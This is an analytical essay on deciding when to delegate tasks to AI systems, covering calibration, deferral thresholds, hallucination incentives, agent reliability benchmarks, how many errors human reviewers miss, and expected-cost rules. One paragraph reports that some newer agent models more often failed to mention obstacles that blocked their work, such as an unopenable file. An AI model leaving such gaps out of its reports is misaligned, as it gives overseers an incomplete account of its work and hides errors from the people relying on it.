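Human error is common enough that keeping AI out of a task can also harm people. Suppose a clinic network's doctors make severe errors in 2 percent of 50,000 visits a year and an AI system would make them in 1 percent. Each year the network waits to adopt the system then results in 500 more severe errors. Few people would blame the decision to wait, because the errors would look like ordinary medical mistakes. The argument is strongest where patients would otherwise have no expert, since doing nothing risked severe harm in 37 percent of NOHARM's cases.

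The argument depends on the AI making severe errors less often than experts, and a better average doesn't guarantee that. Physicians in Nkansah and colleagues' study rated each treatment plan from excellent to very poor.

| Source of the plan | Average score, 0 to 100 | Poor or very poor | Very poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 61.2 | 26.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 20.7% | 11.3% |
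| Claude Opus 5 | 86.6 | 5.3% | 2.0% |

Claude Opus 5 did better than the physicians at every level, so these results support choosing it over them however much weight a clinic gives to the worst plans. Gemini had a slightly better average than the physicians but almost twice as many very poor plans. With 150 cases, that difference could be chance, and reviewers assessed the physicians and the general models in separate rounds.

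One argument for keeping human experts is that professions have institutions to deal with human error. Senior doctors supervise junior ones, pharmacists check prescriptions, regulators suspend lawyers, and injured clients can sue. Unlike a model, a professional can lose their licence, which gives them a reason to be careful. Wu and colleagues note that AI developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, which leaves physicians liable for errors the model made.

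These safeguards miss many errors. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a malpractice claim. About 80 percent of the errors in Singh and colleagues' estimate came from visits with no unplanned return that could have alerted someone to the mistake.

The argument is stronger for errors that repeat. If a hospital suspends a dangerous surgeon, other surgeons can take over the operating list, but if a hundred clinics depend on one model and have to withdraw it, they may all be short of staff on the same day. Similarly, insurers can predict the total claims against thousands of doctors who err separately, but one flaw in a model that all those doctors use could bring many claims at once.

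## Whether the system or its reviewer notices the errors

An error profile includes how noticeable the errors are, because an error that someone notices can be corrected before it does harm. A wrong dose in a discharge letter can put a patient back in hospital, but it does no harm if a pharmacist queries it before the patient goes home.

In delegated work there are two chances to notice an error. The AI system can mark an answer as doubtful or pass the case to a person, which is called deferral. A reviewer can then catch some of the errors that the system did not flag. If someone corrects every flagged error,

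errors that get through = cases × error rate × share not flagged × miss rate

The miss rate is the share of errors that a reviewer fails to catch. Suppose one system makes an error in 4 percent of 1,000 letters but flags 80 percent of those errors, while a second system makes an error in only 2 percent and flags none. If the reviewer catches every flagged error but has a miss rate of 50 percent on the rest, 4 errors get through from the first system and 10 from the second.

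That calculation assumes the same miss rate for both systems. But the errors that a system gives no sign of may also be the hardest for a person to notice.

Engineers have long treated detection as part of reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt failure mode and effects analysis, a standard method in which engineers list each way a system can fail, what causes the failure, how someone could detect it and what would limit the damage. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have broken, so nothing raises an alarm. Pan, Hong and Xie count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person.

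### Three ways to score confidence

Evaluators can ask a system how likely each answer is to be right and compare these figures with the results. A calibrated system is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence. To measure the mismatch, evaluators sort the N answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share correct|

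Here n is the number of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To compute it, evaluators pair every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence / all pairs

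Ties usually count as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A system gets its best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70 percent, its expected score is 0.21 when it states 70 percent confidence and 0.30 when it states 100 percent.

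Suppose two systems each answer ten questions about leases and get seven right.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% on all ten | 90% on seven, 20% on three |
| Right answers | 7 of the ten | 6 of the seven, 1 of the three |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.16 |

System X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a lawyer decide which answers to check. If she has time to redo three of the ten, she has to pick them at random, and on average about two errors will remain among the other seven. With System Y, she would redo the three answers marked 20 percent and leave one error.

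Poor calibration is also easier to repair. If a firm finds from its records that a system's "95 percent" answers are right 80 percent of the time, it can read 95 as 80. It can't do anything similar for System X, which gives every answer the same confidence.

### When to pass a case to a person

A system with useful confidence scores can handle the cases it is surest of and refer the rest to a person. The more cases it handles, the more errors it makes. Suppose a calibrated system works through 1,000 insurance claims. An undetected error costs $500 on average, and having a person decide a claim costs $40.

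| Claims the system handles | Share handled | Errors | Error rate among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | none | $40,000 |
| Confidence of 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | $22,500 |
| 95% or more | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | $19,500 |
| 90% or more | 80% | 25 | 3.1% | $20,500 |
| 80% or more | 90% | 45 | 5.0% | $26,500 |
| All | 100% | 95 | 9.5% | $47,500 |

Giving every claim to the system costs more than giving every claim to people. The cheapest choice here is to give the system 70 percent of the claims and people the rest, which costs less than half as much as using either alone.

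The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Let c be the probability that the answer is right, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a referral. Using the answer costs (1 − c) × L on average, and referring the case costs r. The system should therefore answer only when

(1 − c) × L < r, or c > 1 − r / L

With L at $500 and r at $40, the threshold is 92 percent. If an error on a particular claim could cost $10,000, the threshold for that claim rises to 99.6 percent. A single cut-off is therefore wrong whenever some errors would do much more damage than others.

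In this form, the rule assumes that the person makes no mistakes. If people get a share e of the referred cases wrong, referral costs r + e × L, and the system should answer when 1 − c is less than r / L + e. With a human error rate of 3 percent, the acceptable chance of error rises from 8 to 11 percent, so the claims with 90 percent confidence should also go to the system.

Doctors use a similar rule to decide when to treat a possible disease. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) give its standard form, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds harm / (harm + benefit). They also tested whether language models follow this logic. Four models classified 768 patients as being at high or low risk of diabetes after being told how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm,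 or the reverse. A model should call more patients high-risk as missed cases become worse relative to false alarms, and fewer as false alarms become worse relative to missed cases.

The researchers tried three wordings with each model. The answers moved in the right direction on both sides and in the right order in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. A simple probe of the models' internal activity separated patients with and without diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods do, so the models did contain the relevant information. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024, and current ones may do better. Still, a clinic would be safer applying the threshold in its own software than describing in a prompt how serious each kind of error is and relying on the model to weigh them.

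### Why models guess

A deferral rule works only if the system signals its uncertainty, and the usual tests of AI models discourage this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues explain such inventions in two steps. Models first learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. They show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model at this stage should be expected to invent at least 20 percent of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

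Developers then train the model further and judge it by its test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks that the researchers reviewed marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth was the only one to give any credit for admitting ignorance. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

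Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With probability c of being right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t, so the scoring follows the same logic as Chow's rule. At a threshold of 50 percent a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at 90 percent it loses 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) A model that followed the instructions would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, and evaluators could check whether it did.

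The argument about incentives is convincing because it needs almost no assumptions. But it doesn't show how much less models would invent if every benchmark changed its scoring, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test this. They also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, so a model could learn when to say "I don't know" about a birthday and still be overconfident about a dose.

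### Models that decline to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited test, already penalises wrong answers. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50 percent confident.

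When the test came out in November 2025, most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 scored above zero and the best scored 13. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The firm had removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is larger than the rise from 13 to 54.

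The published figures also show that two strong models behave very differently when they lack an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent wrongly and left only about 10 percent unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, so Claude gave more right answers but also nearly five times as many wrong ones.

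Carbon is a better choice than Claude for anyone who loses more than about half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. With a penalty of 9 points, Carbon would earn about 18 points per hundred questions and Claude would lose 130. This is a little unfair to Claude, which wasn't told about such a penalty and might have declined more often if it had been.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. A model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly, and one that declines every question has a rate of zero but is useless. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the November list, at 4 percent, but wasn't among the top three by score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. In September, according to Artificial Analysis'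 *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1 percent and belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Low error rates can also change when a company measures them differently. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared saved copies of the announcement of GPT-6 Astra. On launch day, the model's stated hallucination rate fell from 4.2 to 2 percent, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said the revised numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. The new model was much better than the old one in both versions, but someone using its rate to estimate errors across 100,000 letters would have expected 4,200 hallucinations from the first version and 2,000 from the second.

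### Reliability in AI agents

Factual questions are a simple case, because the system either answers or declines. An agent that books flights or edits files takes many steps, and anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know whether its report of success is true. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) is the fullest study of this. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

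| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome when a task is repeated; same kinds of action; same order of actions; same use of time and money |
| Robustness | Success despite tool failures; despite changed data formats; despite a reworded request |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations |

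The metric for repeated outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts at a task or fails all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds on four. Scoring constant failure this highly makes sense for delegation, because a manager can give a person the tasks the agent always fails, but it is harder to plan for a task the agent fails one time in five.

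Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web searches and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, made tools fail a fifth of the time and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. There are more elaborate ways to estimate confidence, but most customers can't see inside a commercial model, so they have to rely on its self-reported confidence.

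Reliability rose much less than accuracy over two years of new models. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, average accuracy on the two tests ranges from 16.7 percent for the weakest agent to 80.0 percent for the strongest. Overall reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

Part of that contrast comes from the scale. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and even the weakest agents scored at least 0.84 on robustness, so a third of the average had little room to rise. Consistency ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. Predictability ranged from 0.43 to 0.84, a wide spread that is mostly lost in the average. The data support the narrower conclusion that newer agents are far more accurate and much better calibrated but not much more consistent.

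### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

The Princeton team subtracts each agent's calibration error from 1, so a higher score is better. The worst agent scored 0.36, meaning its stated confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average. The best scored 0.93. Discrimination scores ranged much less widely, from 0.54 to 0.75.

On the airline tasks, OpenAI's models improved in both calibration and AUROC within a few months. Princeton gives GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 60.3 percent, a calibration score of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.57. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5 percent, 0.89 and 0.72 for the later model. These figures are rough because they come from only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also plotted what would happen if each agent declined the cases it was least sure of. For most models on these tasks, this worked no better than declining cases at random,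 though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

On GAIA, discrimination did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows how poorly accuracy predicts discrimination. The most accurate agent solved 79.2 percent of the tasks, but its AUROC was 0.57, hardly better than chance. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8 percent and had an AUROC of 0.76. Both scored 0.80 on the Brier measure (again subtracted from 1). The more accurate agent would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 79 percent confidence on every task, so its varying confidence predicted its success less well than a constant would have.

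A firm that uses every answer unchecked should prefer the more accurate of those two agents. A firm that can redo the doubtful third might do better with GPT-5.5, though it would have to test this on its own cases. It could not tell from the Brier result alone that there was a choice to make.

### Why severe violations stay out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would look excellent in an average. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit, so that no gain in consistency or calibration can offset a decline in it.

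Their own safety score still has this weakness. It is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of cases, and the average severity was 0.6, somewhere between medium and high. Its safety score was nevertheless 0.96. An airline would learn more from the 6.4 percent and from a list of what went wrong. The most common violations across all models were wrong charges and refunds. An AI judge, GPT-4o, identified the violations and rated their severity, and Rabanser and colleagues list this as a limitation.

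In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of their study with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Reliability may be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability within three years, although they expect each further step to be harder than the last. If accuracy becomes high enough, the pattern of the remaining errors may also stop mattering. They think this would take an accuracy of between 99.9 and 99.999 percent for unsupervised work with high stakes. For an organisation that sends 100,000 letters a year, that would mean between 1 and 100 wrong letters a year.

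Agents can also fail to report problems they have encountered. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a sales forecast doesn't mention that the March file would not open, the manager who receives it has no reason to look for a gap in March. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

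### How many errors reviewers miss

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need to be as reliable if a person approves its work before it takes effect. That is true to the extent that the person notices the errors. People who work with automated advice tend to accept it even when it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for those who saw no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did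 not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, scores on the other three must have fallen by about 28 points.

The training evidently didn't make the physicians immune to wrong advice. Liu, Ding and colleagues see such results as a reason to doubt that clinicians' oversight can make up for a system's flaws. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice do worse than physicians with no advice. Half of the cases contained an error, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and people may be less watchful when errors are rare.

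Biro and colleagues measured the miss rate more directly in 2025 by giving 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors on average, and only one dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent it unedited.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 80 percent of the time and the most experienced 82 percent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20 and 46 percent. A hospital that has junior staff check an AI's work because their time is cheaper may be choosing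 the people most likely to agree with its mistakes.

Reviewers also reject output they should accept. The physicians in the NOHARM study discarded sound advice from their assistant, and the Kenyan clinical officers ignored most of the urgent warnings they received. A reviewer who rejects good work and passes bad work can make the result worse than the system's own output.

### Why mostly correct work is hard to check

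Rare errors are easier to miss. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find a tool decide sooner that a picture doesn't contain one.

If reading documents works the same way, a reviewer will miss a larger share of the errors as the AI system improves. Fewer errors would still get through. With the picture-search figures, they would fall from 3.5 percent of the work (50 × 0.07) to 0.3 percent (1 × 0.30). That is about a twelve-fold drop, while the error rate before review falls fifty-fold. A manager who assumes that the reviewer still catches 93 percent of errors will expect 0.07 percent of the work to go out wrong, when the true figure is more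 than four times that.

Fluent writing removes another clue to where the errors are. A junior lawyer who doesn't understand a clause often writes a vague or clumsy sentence about it, and a supervisor learns to check such sentences more closely. A language model can describe a clause it has misread as clearly as one it has read correctly, so the reviewer has to check every sentence against the source with equal care. This takes much of the time that delegation was meant to save.

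Omissions are even harder to notice. To see that a lease summary leaves out a deadline, the reviewer has to think about what the summary should contain before reading it, or work through the lease independently.

Reviewers also learn slowly from their mistakes, because someone who approves a faulty letter usually hears nothing about it. They may take a year without complaints as proof that they checked carefully. Reviewers and their organisation only learn about the errors that somebody notices, so they may underestimate how many they miss.

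### The evidence that review helps

Reviewers who miss many errors still catch some. The clinical officers in the first Kenyan study let 58 percent of the AI's harmful advice into their final notes, but without their review all of it would have gone in.

A reviewer with different expertise can do much better. In 1999, Leape and colleagues reported what happened when a pharmacist joined the daily rounds of an intensive care unit in Boston and checked prescriptions as doctors wrote them. Preventable harm from drugs ordered on the unit fell by 66 percent, from 10.4 to 3.5 cases per 1,000 patient-days. The pharmacist was checking people's work, but the design also applies to reviewing an AI's work, because the check took place before the patient received the drug and the pharmacist knew what to look for.

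Adding reviewers also helps, though less than it would if they missed errors independently. Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it. Students working alone found 63 percent of the errors, and groups of three found 83 percent. Three independent reviewers with the same 63 percent rate would together find 95 percent. The groups found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone, just as several AI models often make the same mistake.

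An AI system can also be a reviewer. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code written by other models. Experts preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of comparisons on naturally occurring errors. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer bugs that did not exist. Code suits this kind of review unusually well because a reviewer can run it to check a criticism.

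Confidence scores and human review work best together. In the insurance example, the system makes 95 errors in 1,000 claims. Suppose a reviewer has time to check 300 claims and catches 63 percent of the errors in them. A random 300 would contain about 28 errors, and the reviewer would catch 18. The 300 claims with the lowest confidence contain 80 errors, and the reviewer would catch 50. If an agent's AUROC is close to 0.5, a reviewer who selects claims by confidence would catch about as many errors as one who selects them at random.

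That approach leaves 15 errors among the 700 claims that the system was surest of, which nobody checks. An organisation can estimate how many errors these claims contain by having someone redo a small random sample from scratch, without seeing the AI's answers. It can also test its reviewers by planting errors. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners spot them and to keep the screeners alert. A clinic could similarly insert wrong doses into draft letters, or remove warnings, and measure how many of these errors its reviewers miss, provided that it corrects them all before the letters go out.

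## Comparing the rules for handing over a task

Deciding whether to delegate a task requires a rule for using the figures on wins, errors and confidence. This section compares five such rules. In each, the current worker is the person who would otherwise do the task.

| Rule | Hand the task over if |
|---|---|
| Win rate | Graders prefer the AI's work to the current worker's in more than 50 percent of blind comparisons, counting a tie as half a win |
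| Acceptable share | At least a set share of the AI's outputs, such as 95 percent, meets a standard chosen in advance |
| Severity tiers | At every severity tier, the AI makes errors that bad or worse no more often than the current worker does |
| Error ceiling | The error rate among the cases the AI does not defer is below a set limit, such as 3 percent |
| Expected cost | Using the AI costs less on average than using the current worker, including the cost of both workers' errors |

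The rules can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose a law firm tests an AI on 1,000 lease summaries. The AI defers none of them, and the firm gets these results.

| | AI | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by graders | 70% | 30% |
| Acceptable summaries | 96% | 94% |
| Severe errors | 8 | 5 |
| Moderate errors | 20 | 40 |
| Cost per summary | $20 | $100 |

The AI passes on win rate, acceptable share and the 3 percent ceiling, with 28 severe or moderate errors in 1,000 summaries. It fails on severity tiers because it makes 8 severe errors and the lawyers make 5. On expected cost, it saves $80,000 in working time, plus $10,000 from making 20 fewer moderate errors if each costs $500. It therefore passes unless each of its three extra severe errors costs more than $30,000.

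The last two rules disagree partly because the firm keeps the $80,000 while its clients suffer the missed deadlines. If clients rarely sue, a firm that counts only its own losses could conclude that a dangerous system saves money. The severity-tier rule doesn't let savings offset extra severe errors, so it protects people who have no say in the decision. But it can also forbid a trade that clients would accept, such as slightly more risk in return for much lower fees.

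| Rule | What it needs | What it misses | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Blind comparisons with the current worker | How large the errors are, and errors that graders overlook | Cheap, reversible work that the user can judge, such as first sketches |
| Acceptable share | A written standard and graders who apply it | How bad the failures are, and how often the current worker fails | Work whose failures all cost about the same, such as product descriptions |
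| Severity tiers | Severity ratings of both workers on comparable cases, in large numbers | Savings that could justify slightly more errors in one tier | Work whose errors hurt other people, such as medical or legal advice |
| Error ceiling | A useful confidence signal and many expert-checked answers | Severity, and people's errors on the deferred cases | High-volume work with clear right answers, such as extracting figures |
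| Expected cost | Costs, error rates and miss rates for each tier | Who bears the harm, and the risk of many errors at once | Work whose errors have a price, such as invoices or insurance claims |

### Fixed standards and ceilings

The best available model can still fall short of what a task requires. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability. But people can also fail a fixed standard. The accountants in Mercor's study averaged about 37 percent, so a buyer who demanded 95 percent would have had to reject them too.

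A person can make up for some of an AI system's failures by taking over the cases it is unsure of. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that needs the least human review to reach a target for the AI and its reviewers together. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of the audits and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent overall, clinicians would have to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. The accuracy figures alone don't show that Sonnet 5 would need 960 fewer reviews in every 10,000 audits.

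The calculation depends on how good the reviewers are:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

If a system answers 70 percent of cases with 95 percent accuracy and the overall target is 93 percent, reviewers have to get at least 88 percent of the remaining cases right. Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting this minimum so an organisation can check whether its reviewers reach it. Their method counts all failures equally unless the user adds a limit on severe ones. A system that just meets the 76 percent target still gets almost a quarter of the audits wrong.

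An error ceiling is the highest acceptable error rate among answers that go out without review. The system handles as many cases as it can without exceeding that rate, whereas Chow's rule sets the cut-off for deferral by comparing costs. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show how an organisation could prove that it meets the ceiling. In their test, one model answers questions about financial reports, and a second model scores each answer and suggests corrections, for up to ten rounds. The system releases the first answer that scores above a threshold and passes the question to a person if none does.

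Before the system goes into use, experts check a fixed number of the answers that different thresholds would release. The method approves a threshold only if the experts find few enough errors. It limits the chance of choosing a policy that exceeds the ceiling to 10 percent.

With a 5 percent ceiling and 1,000 expert checks, the system could handle an average of only 2.5 percent of the questions, largely because 27 of 30 trial runs approved nothing. With 5,000 checks, it could handle 24.2 percent. The AI hadn't improved, but the extra checks made approval more likely. About 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong in both cases.

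Relying on the second model's scores alone was riskier. Policies that released an answer after several scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 handled 77 to 87 percent of the questions, but 5.7 to 8.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

### Showing that an AI is no worse

The severity-tier rule requires a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one thing is worse than another by more than a small margin. An ordinary test for a difference isn't enough, because a small study may find no significant difference even when one exists. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with people at working out how software functions. It counts an agent as non-inferior only if the data rule out that the agent is more than one point worse than people on a scale of understanding.

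For errors, the evaluator estimates the difference between the AI's rate and the current worker's at each severity tier:

upper confidence limit of (AI's error rate − current worker's error rate) < margin

The margin should be smallest for the most severe tier. The AI has to pass at every tier, so a drop in mild errors can't make up for a rise in severe ones. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents that modify themselves. An agent can't adopt an update that fails any of several protected tests, however much the update improves its main score.

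The rule needs a lot of data. If the AI and the lawyers both make severe errors in 1 percent of summaries, the firm needs about 4,900 summaries from each to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the AI's rate is less than half a percentage point above the lawyers'. If the firm cut that half-point margin to zero, an AI that made severe errors exactly as often as the lawyers would pass only about 5 percent of the time, however many summaries the firm collected.

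The evaluator also has to compare a new system with the people who do the work now, so a firm whose lawyers already use AI should test it against those lawyers with their AI tools. Zeinali and colleagues found that the AI model GLM 5.2 matched or beat experts who used AI only about half as often as it matched or beat experts working alone. The experts who used AI also took about 23 percent less time, so replacing them would save less.

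### The expected-cost formula

The full formula includes the cost of doing the task, reviewing it, redoing it and letting errors through:

cost with AI = A + R + q × H + Σ (e × m × L)

cost with the current worker = H = W + Σ (h × L)

A is the cost of running the AI, R is the cost of review, and q is the share of tasks that a person redoes after review. The sums run over the severity tiers. For each tier, e is the share of the AI's outputs with an error of that severity, m is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses, and L is the average cost of an error that gets through. W is the current worker's pay for the task, and h is the share of the worker's finished tasks with an error of that severity. The organisation should use the AI if the first total is lower.

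Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an AI agent's risk more simply, as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They also warn that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average based on a few dozen failures may therefore include no catastrophes, which is a good reason to estimate the severe tier separately.

### GPT-5's figures, from 2025

Patwardhan and colleagues' cost analysis of GPT-5 illustrates the formula, although the model dates from 2025. As calculated earlier, trying GPT-5 once, paying $86 for a review and redoing the task if necessary lowers the average cost from $361 to about $307. This calculation uses a 39 percent win rate, which apparently includes ties, since CoinGeek reports that GPT-5 won or drew 38.8 percent of comparisons. The same approach with the weaker GPT-4o would have cost about $402, more than doing the task without AI.

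In the formula above, q is 61 percent, and the last sum is zero because the analysis leaves out errors that get past the reviewer. By the earlier estimate, about 1.8 percent of GPT-5's outputs were catastrophic. If the reviewer misses half of these, a catastrophic error gets through on about 0.9 percent of tasks. The $54 saving then disappears once a catastrophe costs about $6,000:

$54 / (0.018 × 0.5) = $6,000

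That is the average cost of the errors that get through, including harmless ones. Anna, the condo owner in Surge AI's example, could lose $37,500 if nobody warned her about the deadline and her sale slipped past it. If the sale slipped past the deadline in one case in six, the missing warning would cost $6,250 on average, just above the break-even point.

Experts make catastrophic errors too, so the formula has to subtract those that using GPT-5 avoids. An expert still redoes 61 percent of the tasks, so using GPT-5 avoids only 39 percent of the expert's errors. If experts made catastrophic errors on 1 percent of tasks, the break-even cost would rise from $6,000 to about $10,000. If they made them on 2.3 percent, the two approaches would be equally safe, and GPT-5 would be cheaper whatever a catastrophe cost. GDPval didn't measure the experts' rate, so these figures can't show which approach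 was better.

The estimate may also understate the saving from using GPT-5, because experts judged many of its losing outputs usable and a client might accept them. If the expert redid only the outputs rated bad or catastrophic, the saving would be about $210 per task and the break-even cost about $23,000.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider asking GPT-5 repeatedly until the reviewer accepts an output. This lowers the cost to about $222 and raises the saving to $139. But each task then takes 2.6 attempts on average, and the reviewer could miss a catastrophic error in any of them. This would happen on about 2.3 percent of tasks, so the break-even cost of such an error would still be about $6,000.

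Newer models do much better on this calculation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons. With the same running and review costs, it would save about $220 per task, and a catastrophe would have to cost nearly $100,000 to cancel the saving. This assumes that 3 percent of its losses are still catastrophic and that reviewers still miss only half of those catastrophic errors. Both assumptions could be too optimistic, because easily fixed faults may disappear first and reviewers tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

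### When to review, and who decides

The same reasoning can show whether review is worth its cost. Under the simplest rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation reviews every action an AI agent takes if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise reviews none. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, review is worth its cost only when the expected harm is more than twice that cost. With GPT-5's figures, and counting only the catastrophes it prevents, an $86 review would be worth its cost only if each catastrophe cost more than about $9,400.

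Errors can also affect later actions, as when an agent records the wrong rent and then bases a budget on it. Reviewing some actions can then cost less than reviewing all or none. In one example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the cheapest policy leaves 78 percent of actions unreviewed.

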